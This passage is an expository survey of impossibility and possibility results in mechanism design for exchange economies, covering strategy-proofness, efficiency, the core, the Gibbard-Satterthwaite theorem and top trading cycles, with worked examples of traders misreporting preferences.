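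Schummer's other domain contains homothetic preferences, such as those represented by the utility xy. A trader with homothetic preferences who prefers one bundle to another still does so after both bundles are doubled or halved. When Ana and Ben report the same strictly convex homothetic preferences, the efficient allocations again form the diagonal of the box. Schummer proves that the mechanism must select the same point on the diagonal whichever of these preferences they share.

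To see why, suppose it gave Ana (1, 1) when she and Ben both reported one ranking and (3, 3) when they both reported another. Now suppose Ana instead reports that rice and beans are almost useless to her except in equal amounts. This report ranks (1, 1) strictly above every other bundle that the first ranking placed no higher, so a DSIC mechanism must still give her (1, 1) when Ben reports the first ranking. For the same reason, it must still give her (3, 3) when he reports the second. Ben gets what is left, which is (3, 3) if he reports the first ranking and (1, 1) if he reports the second. If the second is his true ranking, he does better by reporting the first.

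Each trader can therefore secure their part of this fixed point by copying the other's report. If the fixed point doesn't give one trader everything, Schummer constructs preferences for which the mechanism would have to select an allocation that one trader likes less than the fixed point. That trader would then gain by copying the other's report, so the fixed point must give one trader everything and the mechanism must be dictatorial.

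Other theorists have narrowed the domain in different ways. Bonifacio (2015) lists a result by Biung-Ghi Ju for preferences with a constant elasticity of substitution, in which a single number determines how readily one good can replace another. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014), in *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies*, obtained a dictatorship result for a particular set of quasilinear preferences, in which one good works like the money in the market with a buyer and a seller. Their result covers any number of traders but requires continuity and non-bossiness, meaning that no trader can change what others get without changing their own allocation.

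Momi (2011), in *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with many agents*, also cites Hashimoto (2008), who proved the two-trader impossibility for Cobb–Douglas preferences, which with two goods have utility xᵃy for some positive a. This result needs a less direct argument than Ana's straight-line lie, because if the domain contained only Cobb–Douglas preferences, her best lie in the rice and beans economy would guarantee her about 3.99, slightly less than the 4 she gets at t = 2. A mechanism could therefore choose t = 2 and respond to every lie by choosing the stable allocation that is worst for the liar. Hashimoto's result implies that such a mechanism must still fail for some other preferences in the domain.

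A few narrow domains do allow a mechanism that is efficient, DSIC and non-dictatorial. Momi cites one that Antonio Nicolò found in 2004 for goods that are useful only in fixed proportions. But Schummer cites Ryo-ichi Nagahisa's proof that any part of Zhou's domain with such a mechanism is nowhere dense, which means that it doesn't come close to filling even a small region of possible preferences.

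### More than two traders

With a third trader, an efficient DSIC mechanism need not be dictatorial. Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein pointed out in 1981 that a mechanism could give everything to either Ana or Ben, depending only on Cara's report. Cara can't gain by lying because she always gets nothing, and Ana and Ben can't affect the outcome. Zhou conjectured that with three or more traders, every efficient DSIC mechanism has a trader who always gets nothing.

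Kato and Ohseto refuted this for four or more traders in *Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies* (2002). One can construct a simple counterexample by asking Ana, Ben and Cara whether they would rather have a kilo of rice or a kilo of beans, and counting a tie as beans:

| Answers | Who gets everything |
|---|---|
| Ben says rice and Cara says beans | Ana |
| Cara says rice and Ana says beans | Ben |
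| Ana says rice and Ben says beans | Cara |
| All three give the same answer | Dan |

Exactly one row applies to any set of answers. Each of the four sometimes gets everything, but their own answer never affects whether they do, so nobody can gain by lying. The outcome is always efficient because any change would make the person who has everything worse off.

This is an unattractive way to run a market, but nobody has found a much better mechanism that is both efficient and DSIC. Kato and Ohseto asked whether an efficient DSIC mechanism must always give everything to one person, even if that person varies. Momi (2017), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods*, proved that it must when there are at least as many goods as traders. For exactly three traders, Momi's earlier paper confirmed Zhou's conjecture. In that case, one trader always gets nothing,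 and only that trader's report can affect who gets everything. The same paper shows that, for any number of traders, an efficient DSIC mechanism that is also non-bossy must be dictatorial. Tierney (2019), in *On the manipulability of efficient exchange rules*, still described the general structure of efficient DSIC mechanisms for many traders as a difficult open question.

For exchange, however, Hurwicz's theorem holds for any number of traders and goods. Schwartz (2016) states it in this form in *Information in networked world*, but Serizawa extended it that far, thirty years after Hurwicz. Serizawa and John Weymark then showed in 2003 that an efficient DSIC mechanism can't even guarantee everyone some small minimum amount of goods. Momi strengthened this result by showing that such a mechanism must sometimes leave someone with nothing. If all traders start with some of each good, this also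 rules out individual rationality, because anyone left with nothing would be worse off than at the start.

### How often does a mechanism fail?

An impossibility theorem guarantees only that a mechanism fails in at least one case, and a designer might accept failures if they were rare. But Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, showed that if a DSIC mechanism is continuous, meaning that small changes in preferences cause only small changes in the outcome, it produces inefficient allocations on an open and dense set of preference profiles. "Dense" means that arbitrarily close to any preference profile there are others for which the mechanism fails. "Open" means that when it fails for one profile, it also fails for all sufficiently similar ones. The theorem covers exchange economies with any number of traders and divisible goods.

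A fixed-price mechanism is DSIC for classical preferences, but it is efficient only when both traders want to trade the same amount. Suppose the price is one kilo of beans per kilo of rice, Ana and Ben each report how much they want to trade, and the mechanism carries out the smaller amount. This resembles the rules in *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Jackson and Barbera, 1995), which let people trade only in proportions fixed in advance. With utility xy, both traders want to exchange one kilo, and the result is the efficient allocation t = 2. But if Ana's utility is x^1.1 y instead, she wants to sell only 0.905 kilos of rice. Ben would then give up to 1.1 kilos of beans per kilo for a little more rice, and Ana would accept anything above 1, but the fixed price prevents the trade.

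Tierney asks, conversely, how often somebody can gain by lying if we insist on efficiency and individual rationality. Tierney studies one divisible good and money, with quasilinear preferences and no borrowing, so nobody can end up with negative money. The answer depends on how much money people have. For every stable mechanism, the economies in which somebody can gain by lying are dense among those in which the competitive market would leave every trader with some money to spare.

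A dense set can still be negligible, as the set of fractions is on the number line. Tierney therefore proves the stronger result that, for mechanisms meeting a mild technical condition, the economies *without* a profitable lie are negligible in a standard topological sense. The reason is the same as in the example of the buyer and the seller. If a stable mechanism gave nobody a reason to lie anywhere in some small region of these economies, its payments there would have to take the VCG form, and VCG payments don't always balance.

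Tierney's proof uses two kinds of lie. In one, a trader reports nearly straight-line preferences that rank the endowment above what the mechanism would otherwise give them. Ana's lie about her rice is of this kind. At t = 2, her report values her endowment at 5.5 and the bundle (2, 2) at only 5. The other kind of lie can be an arbitrarily small exaggeration.

The conclusion changes when the market would leave some traders with no money. These traders value another unit of the good at more than its price but can't afford it. A mechanism can keep the price fixed and let the others trade as much as they like, while those without money take slightly more or less of the good to make up the difference. The allocation remains efficient because the traders without money still can't buy more. Tierney shows that if the market would make everyone strictly better off, and there are enough copies of each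 trader, a stable mechanism of this kind gives nobody a reason to lie in that economy or in any economy close enough to it.

This exception is limited because the designer has to build the mechanism around one particular economy. Tierney also notes that economists usually justify quasilinear preferences by assuming that the good accounts for only a small part of people's spending. In that case nobody runs out of money, so the exception does not apply.

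### What divisibility changes

The rice and beans economy and the earlier example with the bicycle, tent and guitar have the same problem. Each has several stable allocations, the traders disagree about which is best, and each trader can lie to make the ones that are worse for them appear unstable. Ben's lie about the tent leaves only one stable allocation. Ana's lie about rice leaves a short range, in which her bundle runs from (2.5, 1.75) to about (2.59, 1.88), but she prefers every allocation in it to the market outcome.

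Neither theorem is a special case of the other. Sonmez's proof needs truncated rankings, in which no allocation ranks between the endowment and some better allocation. Continuous preferences over divisible goods can't have such a gap, because for any two bundles of different value there are others of intermediate value. Hurwicz's theorem relies on trades of any size, but a trader with indivisible goods can't respond to a better price by selling a fraction of one.

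Divisibility also removes the safest case, in which Ana and Ben each owned one good and a yes-or-no question was enough. Suppose Ana owns 4 kilos of rice and Ben owns 4 kilos of beans, and both have utility xy, where x is kilos of rice and y is kilos of beans. They can swap any amount at any rate, so every split that gives Ana t kilos of each good and Ben the rest is stable. If Ana reports 2x + y instead, she gets at least 3 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, for a true utility of 6. She gains from this lie whenever t is below 2.45, and Ben gains from the corresponding lie whenever t is above 1.55, so at least one of them always has a reason to lie.

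On the other hand, divisible goods remove some complications. When each person can own several indivisible goods, the core can be empty. With divisible goods and classical preferences, a competitive equilibrium exists whenever everyone starts with some of each good, and its allocation is in the core. The distinction between weak and strict cores also matters much less, as it would have in the housing market if the traders had held a divisible good.

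Dictatorship is also harsher when goods are divisible. In a sequential dictatorship over indivisible goods, the first person to choose might leave things they didn't want. Traders with classical preferences always want more of every good, so the first to choose would take everything.

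## Does the result follow from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is about voting rules, which select one outcome for a whole group based on voters' reported rankings of the possible outcomes. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for lying. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, a year after Hurwicz published his theorem on exchange, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

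Like a voting rule, an exchange mechanism selects a single outcome, here an allocation, based on people's rankings. Some impossibility results for exchange follow from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but others need their own proofs.

### Three outcomes and a dictator

Moreno and Walker (1991), in *Nonmanipulable voting schemes when participants' interests are partially decomposable*, state the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. It assumes that voters may report any ranking and that at least three outcomes are attainable, meaning that each results from some combination of reports. Under these assumptions, every DSIC rule has a dictator, a voter who always gets their highest-ranked attainable outcome (or one of them, if there is a tie).

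Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* gives an example of how a voter can gain by lying under an ordinary voting rule. Three voters choose between a, b and c. An outcome wins if at least two voters rank it first, and otherwise a wins by default. If the voters' favourites are b, c and a, and they report them truthfully, a wins. Suppose the voter who likes b best ranks c second and a last. She does better to report c as her favourite, because c then wins.

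A rule with only two attainable outcomes can be DSIC without a dictator. Bonanno shows that two voters have no reason to lie under a rule that selects b if both prefer it and a otherwise. The yes-or-no swap of Ana's bicycle for Ben's guitar follows this rule, with a as the endowment and b as the swap.

### A proof for two voters

Bonanno proves the theorem for two voters, three outcomes and strict rankings by filling in a table of all 36 pairs of rankings. We can condense the argument, writing xyz for the ranking that puts x first, y second and z last.

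A DSIC rule must select any attainable outcome x that both voters rank first. Since x is attainable, some pair of reports leads to it. If the voters switch one at a time from those reports to rankings with x on top, the outcome must remain x. Otherwise, the voter whose switch changed the outcome could get x back by reporting their old ranking.

1. Suppose Ana reports xyz and Ben reports yzx. The rule can't select z, because Ana could then rank y first, as Ben does, and get y. So it selects x or y. Suppose it selects x.
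2. Ben ranks x last, so if any other report of his led to a different outcome, he would gain by lying. Ana's report of xyz therefore leads to x whatever Ben reports. Her report of xzy must do so too, or she would switch to xyz. Ana thus gets x whenever she ranks it first.
3. Now suppose Ana reports yxz and Ben reports zyx. The rule can't select z, because Ana could get x by ranking it first. It can't select x, because Ben could get y by ranking it first. So it selects y. It must also select y if Ana reports yzx, or she would switch to yxz.
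4. Keep Ana's report at yzx and change Ben's to zxy. If the rule now selected z, Ben would have gained from this report when his true ranking was zyx. If it selected x, Ana could get z by ranking it first. So it still selects y, which Ben now ranks last. As in step 2, Ana gets y whenever she ranks it first.
5. Exchanging y and z in steps 3 and 4 shows that Ana also gets z whenever she ranks it first. She is a dictator. If the rule had selected y in step 1, similar reasoning would have made Ben the dictator.

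*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof for any number of voters. A group is decisive if an outcome always wins when every member ranks it first. All the voters together are decisive. Ninjbat shows that any decisive group of two or more voters contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating the argument leads to a single decisive voter.

To shrink a group, suppose one member, Ana, ranks a first and b last, while the other members rank b first and a last. Everyone outside the group agrees with Ana. Ninjbat proves that the rule must select a or b. If it selects b, the other members get their first choice although everyone else ranks it last, and Ninjbat shows that this makes them decisive without Ana. If it selects a, a few more steps show that Ana alone is decisive.

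### When exchange is a vote

There are eight ways to allocate the bicycle, the tent and the guitar between Ana and Ben. Ben gets whatever Ana doesn't, so each trader's ranking of bundles is also a ranking of the allocations. If the domain includes every strict ranking of bundles, either trader could have any strict ranking of the eight allocations, just as in a vote.

The impossibility for two traders then follows. Each allocation is both traders' favourite under some pair of rankings, so an efficient mechanism can choose any of the eight. If it is also DSIC, it has a dictator. A dictator can take the other trader's goods, so the mechanism isn't individually rational.

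The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't assume efficiency, so it also restricts mechanisms that are DSIC and individually rational but need not be efficient. Such a mechanism must select the endowment when both traders rank it first. If it could also select two other allocations, one trader would be a dictator and could impose one of them on a partner who preferred the endowment, which would violate individual rationality. The mechanism can therefore offer at most one trade. Ana and Ben can have a mechanism that swaps the tent for the guitar whenever both approve, but not one that sometimes makes that swap and sometimes swaps the bicycle for the guitar. This resembles the result that a buyer and a seller can trade only at a posted price.

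Individual rationality reduces the case of more than two traders to the case of two. Suppose everyone except Ana and Ben reports that they like their own endowment best. The mechanism must let those people keep what they have, so it only redistributes Ana's and Ben's goods between the two of them. If the whole mechanism is DSIC, efficient and individually rational, so is this two-trader mechanism, but no such mechanism for two traders exists. Therefore, when traders may have any strict ranking of bundles, the impossibility that Sonmez derived from the core also follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

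Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, use a similar method for one divisible good that people must share out completely. Each person has an ideal amount, and their preferences over other amounts can follow any pattern. With two people, one number describes the division, so they are in effect voting on that number. Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg proved a version of the voting theorem for continuous preferences in 1990. It implies that an efficient DSIC rule for this problem has a dictator, so the rule can't guarantee each person something they like at least as much as half of the good.

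For larger groups, Arribillaga and Bonifacio suppose that one person's ideal amount is exactly an equal share. A rule that guarantees everyone something at least as good as an equal share must give that person their ideal amount, which leaves the same problem with one fewer person. If everyone starts with an equal share, this guarantee is the same as individual rationality.

### Where the voting theorem doesn't apply

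With three or more traders, exchange is no longer simply a vote because, as Postlewaite and Schmeidler note, the usual models assume that people don't care what others consume. In a housing market with three traders, there are six ways to assign the houses. Each trader gets any given house in two of them and is indifferent between those two. Voters could strictly rank six outcomes in any of 720 ways, but a trader with strict preferences over houses has only six possible rankings.

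The theorem's conclusion is false on this smaller domain, because top trading cycles is DSIC, can reach all six allocations and has no dictator. A smaller domain leaves fewer lies to deter, and the voting proof may need some of the lies that are excluded. For example, Step 4 changes Ben's report from zyx to zxy. If x and y give Ben the same house, he is indifferent between them, so he can't have either ranking.

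However, removing some combinations of rankings doesn't always make a DSIC rule without a dictator possible. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, kept only the combinations of strict rankings in which no outcome is better for everyone than another. They showed that a DSIC rule with at least three attainable outcomes still has a dictator if there are more than two voters. Two voters would need exactly opposite rankings, so a lie by either one would produce a combination that had been removed. Every rule would therefore be DSIC, with or without a dictator. With more voters, one can lie and still produce a combination that was kept.

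Indifference to part of the outcome isn't always enough to avoid a dictator either. Moreno and Walker consider a club where every member uses the pool but only some use the spa, so the others don't care how hot the spa is. Under some further conditions, a DSIC rule still has a dictator if the decisions that affect everyone, such as the pool's temperature and chlorine level, can vary in at least two dimensions. They note that their theorem doesn't cover ordinary exchange, because it requires that people might want less of a good.

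If more is always better, the voting theorem does not apply even to two traders. Ana's eight possible bundles have 40,320 strict rankings, but only 48 of these rank every bundle above its parts. All 48 put the bundle of all three goods first. The same is true for Ben, so the traders never agree on a favourite allocation. The direct argument about the tent trade and the bicycle trade still works, because it needs only two rankings for each trader.

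Divisible goods raise the same difficulty, so Zhou needed a separate proof that efficient DSIC mechanisms for two traders are dictatorial. The proof had to assume efficiency because the fixed-proportion rules that Jackson and Barbera studied are DSIC and can reach many allocations without a dictator.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem can't explain why incentive compatibility conflicts with stability when two doctors are matched with two hospitals but not in a housing market. The theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes. If everyone except one doctor and one hospital reports that they want no partner, only two outcomes remain, since the doctor and the hospital either match or don't, and a yes-or-no question is enough to decide between them. Reducing a housing market to two traders also leaves only two outcomes. Sonmez's theorem does explain the difference, because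 the core of a matching market may contain several matchings that participants disagree about, while the core of a housing market contains only one assignment of houses.

### Individual rationality in place of non-dictatorship

A serial dictatorship is a sequential dictatorship in which the order of turns is fixed in advance. It is DSIC because no trader's report affects what is available when their turn comes. With strict preferences, it is also efficient, because any allocation that is at least as good for everyone must give the first trader the same bundle, then the second trader, and so on. But if Ana goes first, she takes the bicycle, the tent and the guitar, and Ben gets nothing.

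With three traders, whether this mechanism has a dictator depends on which definition is used. Ana always gets her favourite bundle, so she is a dictator under Moreno and Walker's definition. But under Gibbard's definition, as Vlek summarizes it in *Allan Gibbard*, a dictator can force any outcome. Ana can't, because she doesn't control how Ben and Cara divide what she leaves. Forbidding dictators in either sense would still allow the earlier mechanism in which three people's answers determine which of four people gets everything. Moreno and Walker found a similar problem in a rule under which two people jointly decide everything for a third, and concluded that more general theorems would need a broader definition of dictatorship.

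Individual rationality rules out all these mechanisms for exchange, however this question of definition is settled, because each can take away someone's endowment and leave them worse off.

It also changes what a report can achieve. Suppose the only possible outcomes are the endowment, the tent trade and the bicycle trade. Ana likes the tent trade best, Ben likes the bicycle trade best, and both rank the endowment last. They disagree in the same way as the voters in step 1 of the voting proof, who disagreed about x and y when z was ruled out. A voting rule can settle this by always choosing Ana's favorite outcome. Ben could report that the tent trade is the worst of the three, but the rule would still select it.

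Ben's lie about the tent works because individual rationality lets him block a trade with the same report: the mechanism can't select a trade that he reports as worse than the endowment.

Individual rationality is a stronger requirement than non-dictatorship in this example, since a dictator could impose a trade that the other person had rejected. The impossibility proof therefore needs only two rankings for each trader, whereas the voting proof for three outcomes uses all six.

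This requirement is still needed when a rule uses chance. The 1973 theorem covers only deterministic rules, and a rule that draws one ballot at random and follows it is DSIC without favouring anyone in advance. In an exchange economy, however, the person whose ballot is drawn could take everyone else's goods.

### Protocols without reports

Yang and Kandasamy's traders never report their preferences, but that alone doesn't stop voting theory from applying to the result. Gibbard proved his theorem for game forms, and a protocol is a game form because it specifies what each player can do and which outcome follows, but not what the players want.

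The result differs from Gibbard's theorem in its domain of preferences. Gibbard's theorem concerns game forms in which every player has a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. Yang and Kandasamy's traders, unlike ordinary traders, care what others hold, but the planner already knows their preferences, so the domain contains only one preference ordering for each trader. If the planner could impose an allocation, there would be no conflict, because the planner could choose a stable one.

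The conflict arises because each exchange needs the consent of both parties. A refusal has much the same effect as Ben's false report about the tent, because a stable protocol must still offer him any other worthwhile exchange that remains. The need for consent also means that no trader can be a dictator in Gibbard's sense, since nobody can force a partner to accept.

The example with four laboratories also involves opposed preferences. When Ana is willing to trade with Ben but not with Dan, everyone gets both datasets if Ben agrees to trade with her, but only he and Cara do if he refuses. Ben and Cara prefer to be the only ones with both, while Ana and Dan prefer complete sharing. Unlike a false report, Ben's refusal doesn't mislead the planner about what he wants, but the planner still has to respect it.

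Yang and Kandasamy's theorem shows only that *accepting every proposal* can't be a dominant strategy, whereas Gibbard's theorem allows the dominant strategy to be anything. But if traders can base their answers on what has happened so far, no stable protocol in the example with only Ana, Ben and Cara gives Ben a dominant strategy of any kind, even though the planner knows everyone's preferences. Suppose the planner first proposes that Ana and Ben trade. Ben should accept if Ana will accept and Cara will refuse everything. He should refuse if Ana will refuse and Cara will trade with him only if he has refused Ana. The same reasoning applies if the planner proposes the trade with Cara first. If the planner proposes both trades at once, Ben should accept only Ana if both women will accept, but accept Cara if Ana will refuse.

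## Which limits on endowments and preferences remove the conflict?

DSIC and stability are compatible in the housing market, where everyone owns and wants exactly one good. They can also be compatible when traders own several goods, if the preference domain excludes enough rankings of bundles.

### Top trading cycles

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf credited David Gale with the algorithm that solves the housing market. It works in rounds:

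1. Each trader points to the owner of their favourite remaining house, who may be themselves.
2. Since there are finitely many traders, following the arrows must eventually lead round in a cycle. Everyone in a cycle takes the house they are pointing to and leaves.
3. The remaining traders start again with the remaining houses.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan own houses A, B, C and D.

| Trader | Owns | Ranking, best first |
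|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B, C, A, D |
| Ben | B | A, B, C, D |
| Cara | C | A, B, D, C |
| Dan | D | C, A, B, D |

In the first round, Ana points to Ben, Ben and Cara point to Ana, and Dan points to Cara. Ana and Ben form a cycle, so they swap houses and leave. In the second round, Cara's best remaining option is house D and Dan's is house C, so they swap too.

Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule. To see why this holds for Cara, we can delay using her report. A cycle stays in place until its members trade, because their favourite remaining houses are still there, so the order in which we clear cycles doesn't affect the result. We can therefore start by clearing every cycle that doesn't include Cara, without using her report. The arrows from every other remaining trader must then lead to her, since there are no cycles without her. Pointing to any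 remaining house therefore completes a cycle, and she gets that house. Her report can't change which houses remain at this stage, so honesty gets her the best of them. Her options here are C and D, while Ana's are all four houses.

The outcome is also in the strict core. Suppose a coalition could redistribute its own houses so that some members gained and none lost. Consider the first of the gaining members to leave the algorithm. This member must receive a house that left in an earlier round, and the owner of that house must belong to the coalition. The owner left before any of the gaining members, so, with no ties in preferences, the owner must get the same house as before. The owner of *that* house must then also be in the coalition and get the same house as before, and so on around the cycle. Every house in the cycle therefore goes to the same person as before, so none is left for the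 member who was supposed to gain.

Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that top trading cycles is the only mechanism for this market that is DSIC, individually rational and Pareto efficient. This follows from Sonmez's theorem, because the core here contains only one allocation. Coreno and Feng show that Ma's conclusion still holds if we replace DSIC with the weaker requirement that nobody can gain by truncating their ranking.

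### Limits on the size of trades

Top trading cycles may require many people to trade at once, which isn't always possible. In kidney exchange, for example, hospitals have a limited number of surgeons and operating rooms. *Endowments-swapping-proof house allocation with feasibility constraints* (Fujinaka and Wakayama, 2023) cites a 2012 proof by Nicolò and Rodríguez-Álvarez that the conflict returns when the size of trades is limited.

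Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara own houses A, B and C, respectively, and can trade only by swapping in pairs. Ana ranks the houses B, C, A; Ben ranks them C, A, B; and Cara ranks them A, B, C. Every pair would like to swap, but only one pair can. The situation is symmetric, so we can assume the mechanism picks Ana and Ben, which gives Ana her first choice and Ben his second.

If Ana instead reports that she would accept only house B, she must still get it. Otherwise, someone who truly would accept only B would gain by reporting Ana's original ranking. But if Ben also reports that he would accept only his first choice, house C, the only swap left is between Ben and Cara, so a stable mechanism must choose it. Ben therefore gains by lying when Ana accepts only B.

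Some restrictions on preferences avoid this problem. Nicolò and Rodríguez-Álvarez showed that when everyone ranks the houses they find acceptable in the same order, as patients might rank compatible kidneys by the donor's age, exactly one pairwise mechanism is DSIC, individually rational and efficient. In this mechanism, traders take turns in a fixed order, and each narrows the remaining individually rational outcomes to those they like best.

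Another solution applies when preferences are single-dipped. If the houses are along a street, this means each trader has a least favourite spot and likes houses better the further they are from it in either direction. Everyone's favourite remaining house is therefore at one end of the remaining houses, so only the owners of the two end houses can be in a cycle. Fujinaka and Wakayama point out that top trading cycles therefore never needs more than two people to trade at once.

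### Ties

The algorithm also needs each trader to have a single favourite. A fixed rule can break ties, and the mechanism is still DSIC because each trader gets one of the best houses on a list they can't influence, but the outcome may not be efficient. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara own houses A, B and C respectively. Ana likes B and C equally and prefers both to A, Ben most wants A, and Cara ranks the houses B, C, A. If the rule makes Ana point to B, she swaps with Ben, and Cara is left with C. Ana would have been just as happy with C, and Cara could then have had B. A rule that made Ana point to C would be inefficient in the same way if Ben most wanted C and Cara most wanted A.

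Sandholtz and Tai (2025), in *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences*, show when fixed tie-breaking is harmless. If everyone agrees about which houses are equivalent, as students might about rooms with the same floor plan, the outcome is efficient and in the core, and no group can gain by misreporting together. On any larger domain, at least one way of breaking ties leads to inefficiency. Their example is a San Francisco school with both ordinary places and places in a Cantonese immersion programme, where some families have a preference between the two and others do not.

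When people disagree about what is equivalent, more elaborate algorithms take account of the ties in choosing which cycles to carry out. Alcalde-Unzu and Molis (2011) and Jaramillo and Manjunath (2012) designed such mechanisms, which are DSIC, individually rational and Pareto efficient. Ties therefore complicate the algorithm but don't bring back the conflict. With ties, however, no efficient mechanism for this market can prevent groups from gaining by misreporting together, as Ehlers proved in 2002. In the example, Ana could help Cara by claiming to prefer C, without making herself worse off.

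### Houses and cars

Suppose each trader owns a house and a car and needs one of each. Hideo Konishi, Thomas Quint and Jun Wako showed in 2001 that the conflict returns with two types of good. Two traders are enough to see why. Suppose the effects of the two possible swaps simply add up:

| What Ana and Ben swap | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Houses only | 2 | 2 |
| Cars only | 1 | −1 |
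| Both | 3 | 1 |

Two outcomes are stable: swapping both goods, which Ana prefers, and swapping only the houses, which Ben prefers. If the mechanism swaps both, Ben can report that he would lose 3 from the car swap instead of 1. He then appears to lose overall from swapping both, so a stable mechanism must swap only the houses. If the mechanism swaps only the houses, Ana can report that she would lose 1 from the house swap and gain 2 from the car swap. Swapping both is then the only trade that appears to benefit both of them, so a stable mechanism must choose it.

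*Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets* (Feng 2023) studies how much efficiency is possible when a mechanism must be DSIC and individually rational. One option is to run top trading cycles separately for each type of good, such as houses and cars. This meets both requirements if each trader's ranking of houses doesn't depend on which car they get, and it leaves no worthwhile trade in which each participant exchanges a single good. But it misses trades that benefit everyone only as a package. Suppose swapping houses would make Ana better off by 3 and Ben worse off by 1, and swapping cars would do the reverse. Both would gain 2 from making both swaps, but Ben would reject the house swap on its own and Ana would reject the car swap.

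The other option is to let people trade only their whole endowments. This works even when the value of a car depends on the house, and it ensures that no two traders would both want to swap everything they end up with. However, people can't swap just their houses. Feng proves that each rule is the only one with its combination of properties, although for the second rule the combination includes protection against group misreporting.

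### Several goods, ranked one at a time

When traders have several goods, one simple restriction that might remove the conflict is lexicographic preferences, under which a trader compares two bundles by the best good that is in one but not the other. A trader's ranking of single goods then determines their ranking of bundles, so top trading cycles extends naturally, with traders pointing to their favourite remaining good until none is left.

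Coreno and Feng cite a proof by Fujita and colleagues that this rule always selects a core allocation under lexicographic preferences. But the rule isn't DSIC. Suppose again that Ana owns a bicycle and a tent, and Ben owns a guitar. Ana ranks the goods guitar, bicycle, tent, and Ben ranks them bicycle, tent, guitar. If both are honest, they swap the bicycle for the guitar, and Ana keeps the tent. But if Ana puts the bicycle first, she points to herself and keeps it. In the next round she wants the guitar and Ben wants the tent, so they swap, and Ana ends up with her two favourite goods.

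Todo and colleagues proved in 2014 that no mechanism can be DSIC, individually rational and efficient even on this domain. Still, under this rule nobody can gain by moving other people's goods to the bottom of their own ranking, which is the usual way to pretend that a good is unacceptable. Ana's lie instead moves one of her own goods up her ranking.

### All-or-nothing preferences

A more drastic simplification removes the conflict. *Strategyproof Multi-Item Exchange Under Single-Minded Dichotomous Preferences* (Aziz, 2019) assumes that each trader has a list of target bundles, is satisfied by any bundle that contains one of them, and is equally dissatisfied with all others. In kidney exchange, the target might be any one compatible kidney.

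Aziz's mechanism chooses only among allocations in which each person either gets a target bundle or keeps everything they own. It goes through the traders in a fixed order and guarantees each one a target bundle if that is compatible with the guarantees already made.

To see that honesty is a dominant strategy, suppose Ana keeps her endowment when she is honest but could get a target bundle by lying. The honest outcome is still available to the mechanism when she lies, so the outcome it chooses instead must rank at least as high in its order of priorities. That second outcome is also available when she is honest, because it gives her something she really wants. Counting her true satisfaction can only improve its position relative to the outcome in which she keeps her endowment, so the mechanism would have chosen it without the lie.

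The proof holds under any limits on the possible exchanges, so these mechanisms can be restricted to swaps between pairs. The pairwise conflict arose because Ben held out for his first choice, which he has no reason to do here because every acceptable outcome is equally good.

The mechanism's results depend on whether unsatisfied traders care about losing their goods. If they would rather keep their endowment than have any other unsatisfying bundle, Aziz's condition is the same as individual rationality, and the outcome is Pareto efficient among the permitted exchanges. If they don't care what happens to their goods, the condition is stricter than individual rationality, and the mechanism may leave goods that others could use with traders who have no use for them.

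Aziz shows that dropping the stricter condition can bring the conflict back. In his example, three traders each own three goods, need three that they like, and can only swap goods one for one. Since nine goods can't all be paired, at most two traders can be satisfied. The third can refuse a good that nobody else wants, so that its owner can't trade it away and becomes the unsatisfied one instead.

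### Three classes of goods

People with several goods often care how many of them they can improve. Manjunath and Westkamp (2021), in *Strategy-proof exchange under trichotomous preferences*, study workers who exchange shifts and must end up with as many as they started with. Each worker divides the shifts into three classes:

- desirable shifts, which may include some of their own;
- their own remaining shifts;
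- other people's remaining shifts.

Workers like all shifts in a class equally, and replacing a shift with one from a higher class makes a bundle better.

The mechanism again takes the workers in a fixed order. It begins with all allocations in which nobody receives a shift from their bottom class or ends up with fewer desirable shifts than they started with. The first worker keeps only the allocations that give them the largest number of desirable shifts, and each later worker narrows the remaining set in the same way. Manjunath and Westkamp prove that the mechanism is DSIC, individually rational and Pareto efficient.

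Their later paper, Manjunath and Westkamp (2025), in *Marginal Mechanisms For Balanced Exchange*, shows how little room there is to enlarge this domain. The conflict returns if workers can put other people's shifts in the middle class, provided that there are at least four workers and one of them has two or more shifts. Their proof uses preferences equivalent to these, where each worker would refuse any bundle containing a shift that isn't listed:

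| Worker | Has | Desirable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Monday | Wednesday | Monday, Friday |
| Ben | Tuesday | Wednesday | Tuesday, Friday |
| Cara | Wednesday, Thursday | Monday, Tuesday | Wednesday, Thursday |
| Dan | Friday | Thursday | Friday |

Suppose a mechanism has all three properties.

1. Ana and Ben can't both get Wednesday. Suppose Ben doesn't; otherwise, exchange their roles. He must not be able to get it by claiming that he would refuse Friday. So if he makes this claim, he keeps Tuesday, and Cara can't have it.
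2. With Ben's claim fixed, Cara must not be able to get both Monday and Tuesday by lying. Suppose she reports that Monday is only acceptable, like her own shifts. If this got her Tuesday, Ben would have to take Wednesday. Efficiency would then require Dan to get Thursday, Ana to get Friday and Cara to get Monday, so Cara would have both shifts she really wants. The report must therefore not get her Tuesday.
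3. But suppose she reports that she would refuse Monday altogether. The only worthwhile trade is then her Wednesday for Ben's Tuesday, so an efficient mechanism must give her Tuesday. Someone whose true preferences were the ones Cara reported in step 2 would gain by making this report instead.

Friday is essential because Ana and Ben will accept it even though they do not want it. This lets other people trade, and Ana and Ben can change the outcome by refusing it.

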